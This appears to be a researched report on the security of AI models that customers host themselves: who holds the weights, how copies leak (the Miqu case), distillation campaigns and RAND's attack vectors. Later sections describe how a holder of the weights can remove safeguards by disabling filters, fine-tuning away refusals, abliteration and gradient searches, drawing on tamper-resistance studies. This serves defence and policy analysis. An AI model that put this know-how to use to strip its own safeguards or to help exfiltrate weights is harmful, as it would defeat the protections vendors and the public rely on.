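# Security risks of AI models and code that customers hold or host themselves

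## Who holds the files in each form of deployment

A company that has trained an AI model can sell the use of it in two ways. It can offer a hosted service, keeping the model on machines that it or a cloud partner controls and answering customers' requests over a network. Or it can place the model's files on equipment the customer holds, such as a server in a data centre, a phone, a car or a household appliance. The buyer of a hosted service sends its data to somebody else's computers and depends on the vendor to keep the service running. When the vendor hands over the files, whoever has them may copy, alter or study them, or keep using an old version long after the vendor has fixed it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, an argument about running large language models on customers' premises, describe local hosting as a shift of risk in which the customer keeps control of its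 data, while the vendor loses control over how people use the model and faces a greater danger of theft.

The files that vendors guard most closely contain the weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model to produce outputs, a process called inference. A working product contains much more than the weights, and its parts can be in different places.

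### The parts of an AI product

Suppose a bank buys an assistant that helps its programmers write and correct code. The assistant is built on a model's weights, which inference software loads onto specialised chips. This software also feeds each request to the model and returns the result. The programmers work only with the application code, such as a window or a command-line tool that opens files, assembles a request and applies the suggested change. Vendors sell these layers under separate names. For example, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Code, for software development, and Claude Cowork, for office work, as applications that sit on top of Anthropic's Claude models.

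The application also adds a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions placed before every request. The bank's prompt might include instructions to follow the house coding style and never print account numbers. Input and output filters are separate programs that check for forbidden requests or dangerous answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, runs such checks on Bedrock, its service for models from several vendors. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, these automated checks look for breaches of AWS's own terms and the model vendors' terms. The checks are part of the service, so a customer who received only a file of weights would not get them.

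Two more parts are easy to forget. The first is the credentials, the keys and passwords the assistant needs to open the bank's code store or databases. They are separate from the model, but an intruder may well find them more useful than the weights. The second is the code the model generates, which the bank's programmers copy into the bank's own software. The bank ends up with this code in every form of deployment, even when it has no access to the weights.

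One product can have several holders. The application may be on the bank's laptops while a cloud company holds the filters and the weights. Even the maker of a model may have no access to the place where it runs. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a vendor delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS makes a deep copy of the vendor's inference and training software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Vendors cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS is therefore a custodian, an organisation that holds a copy of the weights, alongside the company that trained the model.

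### Six forms of deployment

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) treat a general-purpose model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in Europe through a software library, a programming interface, a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own infrastructure, a web chatbot or a mobile app. These routes differ greatly in security, so the table sorts them by who usually controls what, though a particular contract may change this.

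| Form | Who holds the model files | Who administers the machine | Who can see the prompts | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Vendor or its cloud partner | Vendor or cloud partner | The host, within limits set by its terms | The host |
| Dedicated instance in a cloud (capacity reserved for one customer) | Vendor or cloud partner | Vendor or cloud partner; the customer manages its own accounts | The host, within limits set by its terms | The host |
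| Vendor-operated on-premises hardware | The operator, on machines in the customer's building | The operator | The customer, and nobody else if the operator's safeguards hold | The operator |
| Self-hosted closed weights (licensed to chosen customers, not published) | The customer, with the vendor keeping its own copy | The customer | The customer | The customer, once the vendor supplies a new version |
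| On-device model | Whoever has the device, often in encrypted form | The maker controls the system software; the owner controls the object | The owner, unless the app sends data out | The maker or app developer, when the device connects |
| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs that copy | Each holder separately, or nobody |

The column on prompts leaves out the most variation, even within one company's service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock keeps no prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so AWS keeps prompts and outputs for those models for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them but do not pass them to Anthropic. A customer who switches models within the same account can therefore change who can read its requests. Customers can also choose who runs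 the service, since Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways for AWS customers to reach the same family of models, one operated by Anthropic and the other by AWS.

### Possession and permission

Someone with permission to query a model can send inputs and receive outputs for as long as the host provides access. This is enough for ordinary work and for distillation, in which a rival trains a new model to imitate the old one from its outputs. Someone with a usable copy of the model can also read the weights and internal computations (white-box access), change them, duplicate the model, and keep using it after the contract ends. The contract may forbid all of this, but the vendor cannot stop it by cutting off access.

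Many vendors let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, by uploading examples through a programming interface. The customer alters the model without ever holding its files. When the European Commission considered whether the original company or the downstream one counts as the modifier of a model, it left the question to case-by-case assessment. It noted that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gave fine-tuning through an interface as its example.

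"On-premises" sounds as though it settles the question of possession. It does not, and two cases show why.

In December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres for the first time. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes a product called AI Factories, in which the customer supplies floor space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the machines. Inference happens on chips in the customer's building, so the weights must be there too, but the customer cannot administer the machines that hold them. AWS says that only its personnel may operate the infrastructure, and that even they cannot log in to the host computers or read their memory. The customer buys permission to query the model, decides which accounts may use the system, and can keep prompts and responses on its premises. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* states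 that the scheme is not a download of the model, and points out that the assurances about access come from the companies themselves.

A customer can own the hardware that runs a model without managing the software. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on Nvidia systems that customers can buy through Google or their usual suppliers, but the software is a fully managed Google product. It comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks.

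The second case is the reverse of the first. Poolside, which sells AI tools for programmers, lets customers install its product in their own AWS accounts. The customer rents machines in Amazon's buildings, but the customer's administrators run the cluster. Poolside says new installations can serve models from graphics processors inside that cluster, so the model files are on machines the customer controls. Older installations could use Bedrock for inference instead. The two setups look much alike from outside because both run the same application in the customer's account, but with Bedrock the model runs on a service that AWS operates.

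A bank that runs Claude in its own building may therefore have less control over the weights than a start-up that rents a server on another continent. The term "on-premises" is also used loosely. TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud* applies it to leased hardware, private clouds and shared data centres as well as the customer's own rooms. That definition is reasonable for planning capacity, but for security it is better to ask who has administrator rights on the machine where the weights are in use, and who has physical access to it.

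### Who might attack

A customer can be a difficult adversary for a vendor because it has lawful access to the building, as much time as it likes and, where it administers the machine, every password. It may want to avoid renewing a licence, build a competing model, or just remove a restriction that gets in its way. Huang and colleagues plan for roughly this kind of opponent. They assume that the adversary knows the model's architecture, can read any weights the vendor has left unprotected, and can query the whole model. They also cite earlier work in which attackers recovered a model's parameters from processors and memory, which is a reason not to rely on a locked cabinet alone.

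An employee of the customer can do much of the same without the employer's knowledge. The contract is little help in that case, because the organisation that signed it did not intend the breach. A single administrator may be able to copy everything if the customer hosts the weights, but has only an account that can send queries if the operator runs the machine.

The intruder comes in over the network and gains the same access as the compromised account or computer. IBM's breach report for 2026, cited in *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026), found that more than 20 per cent of organisations reported breaches aimed at AI models or applications. The figure combines models and applications, so it does not show how often attackers sought the weights, and credentials or customer data are at least as likely a target.

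A thief who takes a phone, vehicle or robot has the hardware without the owner's password, and can work on it for as long as they like where no one is likely to notice. The vendor of a model in a mass-market product has to assume that some buyers will also try to break into the hardware, because anyone can buy the product.

Unlike all of these, a dishonest supplier targets the buyer. The supplier may be the company that trained the model, a stranger who has re-uploaded an altered copy, or the author of a software library that the inference program loads. It acts before delivery, so running the product behind the buyer's own firewall does not remove what is already in the files. Buyers of hosted services face a related risk from the host's own staff. AWS addresses this risk by promising that its operators cannot log in, a promise that a buyer who administers its own machines does not need.

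### Why buyers want local copies

Companies that ask for AI on their own premises talk about their data and seldom say that they want the weights. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports the reasons of three organisations interested in the AI Factories offer. Akbank, a Turkish bank, cited national rules requiring banks to keep systems and data inside the country. Forlex, a Brazilian legal-technology firm, cited lawyers' duty of confidentiality. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, said only that it was exploring the product and weighing technical feasibility and cost along with its requirements for digital sovereignty, a loose term for control over one's own systems and data.

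The best recent survey evidence supports this. BARC, a research firm, questioned 329 people in June and July 2026 for the software company Actian (2026). Of the organisations covered, 76 per cent said that deploying AI outside the cloud had become more important over the past year. The leading internal reason was data sensitivity, at 55 per cent. Among external pressures, 45 per cent named requirements from customers, partners or contracts, and 42 per cent named dependency on particular providers. IT-Online's *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,500 technology leaders by the software firm Cloudera, which found that 82 per cent of those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa let data-location or jurisdiction rules influence where they run AI.

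Speed and isolation matter to fewer customers. TechTarget gives the example of a factory that inspects products by camera on a moving line, where a delay of a few seconds spoils the inspection and a dropped connection stops it. Ships, mines and military sites have similar needs, and some cannot connect at all.

The evidence on cost is mixed. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Oxide, which sells racks for in-house computing, said in an interview that economics is the main reason for bringing AI work in-house, with the location of the models a close second (Knight, 2026, *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*). In BARC's survey, only 37 per cent named cost as a benefit, against 62 per cent for privacy and confidentiality. Owning the machines pays off when they are busy, but in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 per cent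 of enterprises with AI in production said that the graphics processors they use stand idle at least half the time. The owner also has to pay for power, cooling, repairs and staff who can install patches.

All this shows real demand, though the surveys somewhat overstate it. Their sponsors sell products for the market they describe. A summary of Omdia's research for Schneider Electric (2026) claims that 55 per cent of enterprises "choose on-prem, owned infrastructure", but the text beneath it describes enterprises that intend to own at least part of their AI infrastructure. In BARC's survey, 77 per cent of organisations still use the cloud for some of their AI work. The published figures also measure where the work runs, which, as the AWS and Poolside cases show, is a poor guide to who has the weights.

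Most of the buyers' reasons do not require them to hold the files themselves. A machine that AWS or Google operates in the customer's building can satisfy a data-location rule, keep a law firm's documents on site and answer quickly, and an air-gapped one can serve a site with no connection. The exception is independence from the vendor. A machine that only the supplier can operate gives a customer little protection if the supplier raises its prices, retires a model or cuts off access, as happened when hosted models were suspended in June 2026. A customer worried about this needs a copy it can run by itself, which for most buyers means open weights. Many are not yet ready to act on this. Among the enterprises that answered VentureBeat's question, 27 per cent could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

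## Copying a model from a customer's machine

The argument that a vendor cannot stop a self-hosting customer from keeping a copy of a model has three premises:

1. To run a model, a machine must hold its weights in memory in a form the processor can use.
2. Whoever fully controls a machine can read its memory.
3. A copy of the weights is exact, and making it leaves the original in place.

If these premises are true, a customer that fully controls the machine can keep the model. To prevent this, a vendor has to make one of the premises false or make the customer unwilling to keep it.

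### From memory to a working copy

A vendor can encrypt the model's files before sending them, but this protects them only in transit and on disk. The inference software has to decrypt the weights before the chips can calculate with them. According to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the software moves the weights into the graphics processors' own memory when the service starts, and they stay there unencrypted for as long as it runs. The paper adds that popular inference programs store the weights in long unbroken blocks and read them in a predictable order, so an attacker who has the raw bytes but no record of their layout can still work out where each layer of the model begins and recover its values.

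Jain and colleagues cite two earlier attacks. In Hermes, researchers rebuilt a neural network without any loss by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its graphics chip. In TunnelS, researchers modified driver software on a machine that took no part in the inference, and read the graphics memory while the model kept running. A customer that hosts the model would seldom need such methods. Its administrators choose the operating system and the inference program, and they usually have the model file on disk and any key that decrypts it.

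The premise about control is nearly true by definition, since a customer that cannot read part of a machine's memory does not fully control the machine. The argument therefore applies only to customers that do have full control, such as a bank that installs licensed weights on its own servers. As it stands, it does not cover a bank with AWS's machines in its basement, because the bank cannot log in to them. But the bank does have physical access, and Jain and colleagues include among their attackers a person who can attach a recording device to the server's wiring.

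Digital copies are exact. According to SecurityWeek, an advanced intruder can enter, take the weights and leave without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. The copy is also easy to use. A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists only two further requirements: chips for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A customer that has been running the model already has both.

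Most protections try to remove one of the conditions that copying depends on. If the vendor keeps part of the model on its own machines or inside a protected chip, the customer's memory never holds a complete set of usable weights. Jain and colleagues try to achieve something similar in software by shuffling the model's layers and scattering them across the graphics memory, so that a raw capture is unintelligible. They report almost normal speed on Llama and Qwen models. However, they aim to make copying harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and they exclude attackers who have taken control of the server's operating system, which a self-hosting customer controls from the start.

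Enclaves and vendor-operated hardware are meant to undermine the premise about control by preventing the customer from fully inspecting the machine. A watermark makes each customer's copy slightly different, so a leaked copy may be traceable to its source, but it doesn't prevent copying. Contracts affect the customer's motives but none of the three premises.

### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy a model over a network is the model's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The size is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each is 280 billion bits, or 35 gigabytes, and takes just under five minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit a second. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte, and takes a little over two hours.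 Real transfers lose some speed to overheads, but many data centres have much faster links. At 10 gigabits a second, the two models would take 28 seconds and about 13 minutes.

A thief can also shrink the model before moving it. Quantisation does this by storing each weight in fewer bits, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35.

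RAND's researchers expected the size of frontier models to help the defender by making copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is true if the defender controls the network. If a vendor's server can send out no more than 1 megabit a second, it can still send roughly 20,000 English words a second, but copying out the trillion-parameter model would take about 93 days. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this sort among its measures for high security. Some of the experts it interviewed thought these limits would work well without hindering legitimate use, while others expected them to fail and to seriously disrupt normal work.

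The disagreement hardly matters on a self-hosted server, because the customer sets any such limit, keeps the network logs, and can copy the model to a portable drive without using the network.

### How many custodians can keep a secret

Every customer that receives the weights is another place they can leak from. If each of n customers has a yearly chance p of leaking the model, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 customers and a 1 per cent chance each, the chance that none of them leaks the model in a year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39.5 per cent. Over three years it rises to about 78 per cent.

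The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real rate, and the known cases are a minimum because copying can go unnoticed. The risk also varies between customers. If 49 customers each had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of having the model copied, and one careless customer had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one copying in a year would be about 37 per cent. Without the careless customer it would be about 22 per cent, so a vendor may reduce the risk more by refusing one buyer than by tightening the rules for all the others.

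The assumption that customers' risks are independent is doubtful, but dropping it does not always raise the estimated chance of a leak. If the risks were perfectly linked, so that each year either every customer leaked or none did, the chance would be 1 per cent. Customers share some risks, because many run the same inference software and one flaw in it can expose them all. But such a flaw usually adds to the customers' separate risks. If the first example also included a 5 per cent yearly chance of a flaw that opened every site at once, the total would rise from just over 39 per cent to just over 42.

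Attackers already look for mistakes that many customers make. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most AI tools use the same kind of interface, so a single scanning program can find company gateways, hastily built test systems, and self-hosted model servers that their owners have left open.

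These intruders wanted to run other people's models at the owners' expense, and querying a server does not by itself give anyone its files. This is therefore evidence of carelessness common among server owners, not of theft of weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, includes a prediction that customised models on companies' own servers will become targets too.

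The vendor keeps its central store whether or not customers also hold copies. That store is a richer target and will attract better attackers than any single customer would, but distributing copies would lower the overall risk only if it drew attackers away from the store on a very large scale. Even if distribution made the store perfectly safe, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of a leak from at least one of the 50 customers, so the overall risk would fall only if the store had been more likely than that to leak before.

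The objection does apply to customers' data, since a break-in at a host can expose many companies' prompts at once. Several companies may also hold copies of a hosted model, as Amazon does with other vendors' models. RAND advises gathering all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which its researchers consider a precondition for many other controls. They give examples of other sensitive data being exposed through stray copies. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a thief took a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had personal records of 17.5 million people.

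### The Miqu leak

The best-documented leak from a customer involves the French AI company Mistral. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files under the name miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reported that the instructions for prompting the model matched those for Mistral's models, and that people wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

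The model quickly attracted attention because it performed well. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests by users, it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly. It also beat the commercial Mistral Medium in some tests and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was his company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few selected customers, and Mensch said it had distributed the model "quite openly". He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did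 not ask for the files to be taken down. By then another user had produced an unquantised version, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, expected altered versions to follow.

This case includes each step of the copying argument. The customer had usable weights, one of its employees could read them, and Mistral still had its original. The employee seems to have acted without the employer's agreement. But Mensch's statement is the only account of how it happened, and he did not name the customer or explain how the employee got the files.

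The case is weaker evidence about models that a vendor guards carefully. Mistral had shared this model freely and had since built better ones, so it had little to lose and little reason to contest the leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Mistral's model and Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. Two known cases are too few to estimate a yearly rate, especially when the number of shared copies is unknown.

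### RAND's attack vectors on a customer's site

RAND's study remains the most detailed public account of how someone might steal weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories. They found that most of these vectors had been used in real attacks on some kind of computer system. The experts judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, against the defences of an average technology company.

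The RAND researchers focused on AI companies protecting their own weights, though on-premises deployment was one of the five settings they considered. The last column of this table applies to a customer that hosts the weights itself. It is an inference from RAND's categories and does not come from RAND's scores.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Examples | On a self-hosting customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
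| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacks on software that lacks the latest fixes | Easier if the customer installs fixes late |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Phishing, weak or exposed passwords | More accounts to attack, which the vendor cannot close |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or back doors in encryption and login systems | Similar for outsiders; the customer's administrators do not need it |
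| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Wrong settings; extra, less secure copies | Easier, since the delivery creates an extra copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in AI software; imitation through queries | Easier, as the vendor cannot watch the queries |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap; reading signals that equipment gives off | Depends on the site; easier for people in the building |
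| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, opening protected hardware | Much easier, since the customer's staff may enter |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or contractors | More suppliers, whom the vendor did not choose |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates | Easier, since the vendor does not vet the staff |

Some customers, such as defence ministries, may guard their buildings better than a young AI company does, and an air-gapped site removes many routes for remote attackers. But an expert told RAND that automated tests detected unintended communication about 300 times a year on secret government networks meant to have no link to the internet. An air gap also doesn't stop an employee from copying the model to a drive and carrying it out.

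RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. A Level 1 system should withstand amateurs, and a Level 2 system most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 adds organised criminals and insiders, and Level 4 adds most ordinary operations by the leading state-backed groups. A Level 5 system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

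A customer's employee who wants to copy the model is an insider, so a vendor worried about another leak like Miqu should ask for Level 3. At that level, people can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and guards regularly sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. With 50 customers, even three administrators at each would make 150 people, not counting the vendor's own staff.

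RAND's security levels do not fit a customer that wants to keep the model for itself. All of the measures depend on a defender who wants the weights to stay where they are. On a self-hosted server, that defender is the customer, which could pass every inspection and then approve the copying.

RAND's later work has moved further towards concentrating weights in a few places. The 2024 study concluded that Level 5 was not yet achievable. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a data center design that would reach it, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Another RAND study extended the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It found these much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a company can secure its weights in one place. A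 vendor that licenses 50 copies of its model loses much of that advantage.

### Imitating a hosted model

Customers of a hosted service never have the weights on a machine they control, so they can't copy them from there. They can still try to use the model's answers to recover its weights or imitate it. RAND distinguishes model extraction, in which the attacker works out the weights from the answers, from distillation, in which the attacker trains another model to imitate the original without needing its weights. Researchers have extracted one component of several OpenAI models, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether extracting a whole model would be very easy or obviously infeasible.

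Companies whose models are targeted say that distillation now happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why no single account need look unusual. Resellers supplied the access, and one managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

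The laboratories mainly wanted skills in reasoning, programming and tool use. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

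Anthropic based these accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can check little of this evidence. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The US government made a broader accusation in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

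In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. At least some of the dates or names must be wrong, though this does not refute the general charge. The practice is not confined to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions an OpenAI announcement that Elon Musk had admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output.

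Distillation takes much more effort than copying a file. The imitator has to collect millions of answers without losing its accounts, then pay to train a model that may still fall short of the original. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, doubted whether the abilities of distilled models would last as detection methods improved. But the agencies said that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper for the companies they accused. Both claims may be right, since an imitation can be worth having even if its maker has to keep collecting answers from the original.

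The host can also respond during the campaign by looking for accounts that work around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their maximum use at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures that the agencies recommend, such as giving suspected imitators less detailed reasoning or quietly passing their requests to a weaker model. But a customer with its own copy of the weights can collect as many answers as its chips will produce, and the vendor sees none of the requests. On vendor-operated hardware, the customer has to distil through queries like any other user, but the vendor may have fewer signs of copying to go by if the prompts and responses stay on the customer's premises.

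### Access that a host can cut off

Strangers can also get into a hosted model through someone else's access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, to only about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access to guess where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems.

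David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and said that each additional person made a leak more likely. The earlier calculation about custodians of files applies to accounts in the same way. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was that a chat group had done so.

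The article describes people sending requests to a model on somebody else's machines and doesn't mention anyone taking the weights, although its headline calls the incident a leak. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, but Anthropic could end that access by cancelling the contractor's credentials or moving the model. Mistral had no equivalent option, because everyone who had already downloaded the Miqu files would still have had a working model even if Hugging Face had deleted them.

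Cutting off an intruder's access to a model prevents them from getting new answers, but they keep the answers they have already saved, which may describe a software flaw or serve as training data for a rival's model. Someone who has copied the model file can keep asking it questions for as long as they have a machine to run it.

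## Changing a model and removing its safeguards

Vendors train most commercial models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and place further checks around the models they host. A customer with its own copy can run it without those checks and try to undo the training.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

If the bank moves its coding assistant from a hosted service to its own servers, it loses the host's filters, per-account request limits and staff review of suspicious use. The vendor can supply filters with the model, but the bank's administrators decide whether to run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

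The bank cannot leave out refusal training in the same way, because that training changed the model's weights. A vendor can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What the holder of a copy must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and rate limits | The host's servers | Nothing |
| Review of use by staff | The host's logs | Nothing |
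| Input and output filters | Separate programs | Leave them out or switch them off |
| System prompt | Text that the application adds | Edit the text |
| Refusal training | The weights | Train it away, suppress it while the model runs, or find inputs that defeat it |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Teach the model the subject, or supply the information with each request |

The last two rows require different kinds of effort. A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the information, in which case an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find material to train it on.

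### What white-box access adds

Anyone who holds a copy of a model can fine-tune it on any examples they like. They can also edit its internal representations, the numbers it computes while turning a request into an answer. One such edit, known as abliteration, suppresses the internal pattern behind refusals. An attacker with the weights can also calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Gradients let the attacker search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, whereas someone attacking a hosted model mostly has to guess.

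Nobody else sees a holder's failed attempts, and the holder loses very little by them, whereas someone who sends thousands of dubious requests to a model hosted by its provider may lose their account.

Computing power is seldom the obstacle either. In one set of experiments, described below, the heaviest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour, that is about $136. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (A step is one update of the weights.)

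### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match.

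After further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. Training on 264 practice hacking challenges produced gains too small to distinguish from noise. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

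OpenAI's threshold for concern is a level it calls High. In biology, a model at this level meaningfully helps novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

Because the refusals had failed, the case for release depended on the model being too weak to do much harm without them, and on other open models being nearly as good already. Wallace and colleagues recognise that this may not last. They expect that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continues, and they warn that a series of releases could get there without any single one making a clear difference. A vendor that wants to license its best model to customers cannot make the same case for release if the model is already above the threshold.

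The study may also have underestimated the model's potential. The researchers' training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Still, the test was unusually direct, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose maker had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

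### Attempts to make safeguards last

Many researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

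The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with any request but answers few questions correctly. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent when the researchers removed the limit.

Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the most effective attack averaged 0.84. The few larger models tested were no more resistant. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18, too large a loss for the defence to be of much use to a paying customer.

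Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of harmful examples, while the best defence tested by other researchers lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. This may be because developers test against the attack they had in mind. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models defended against harmful fine-tuning without doing any fine-tuning. They used simple, well-known methods to raise the success rate on three sets of harmful requests from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. They explain that the defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful, when the model has usually learned it already.

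If that explanation is right, a model that never learned the material should be much harder to misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training some of the models, the researchers removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

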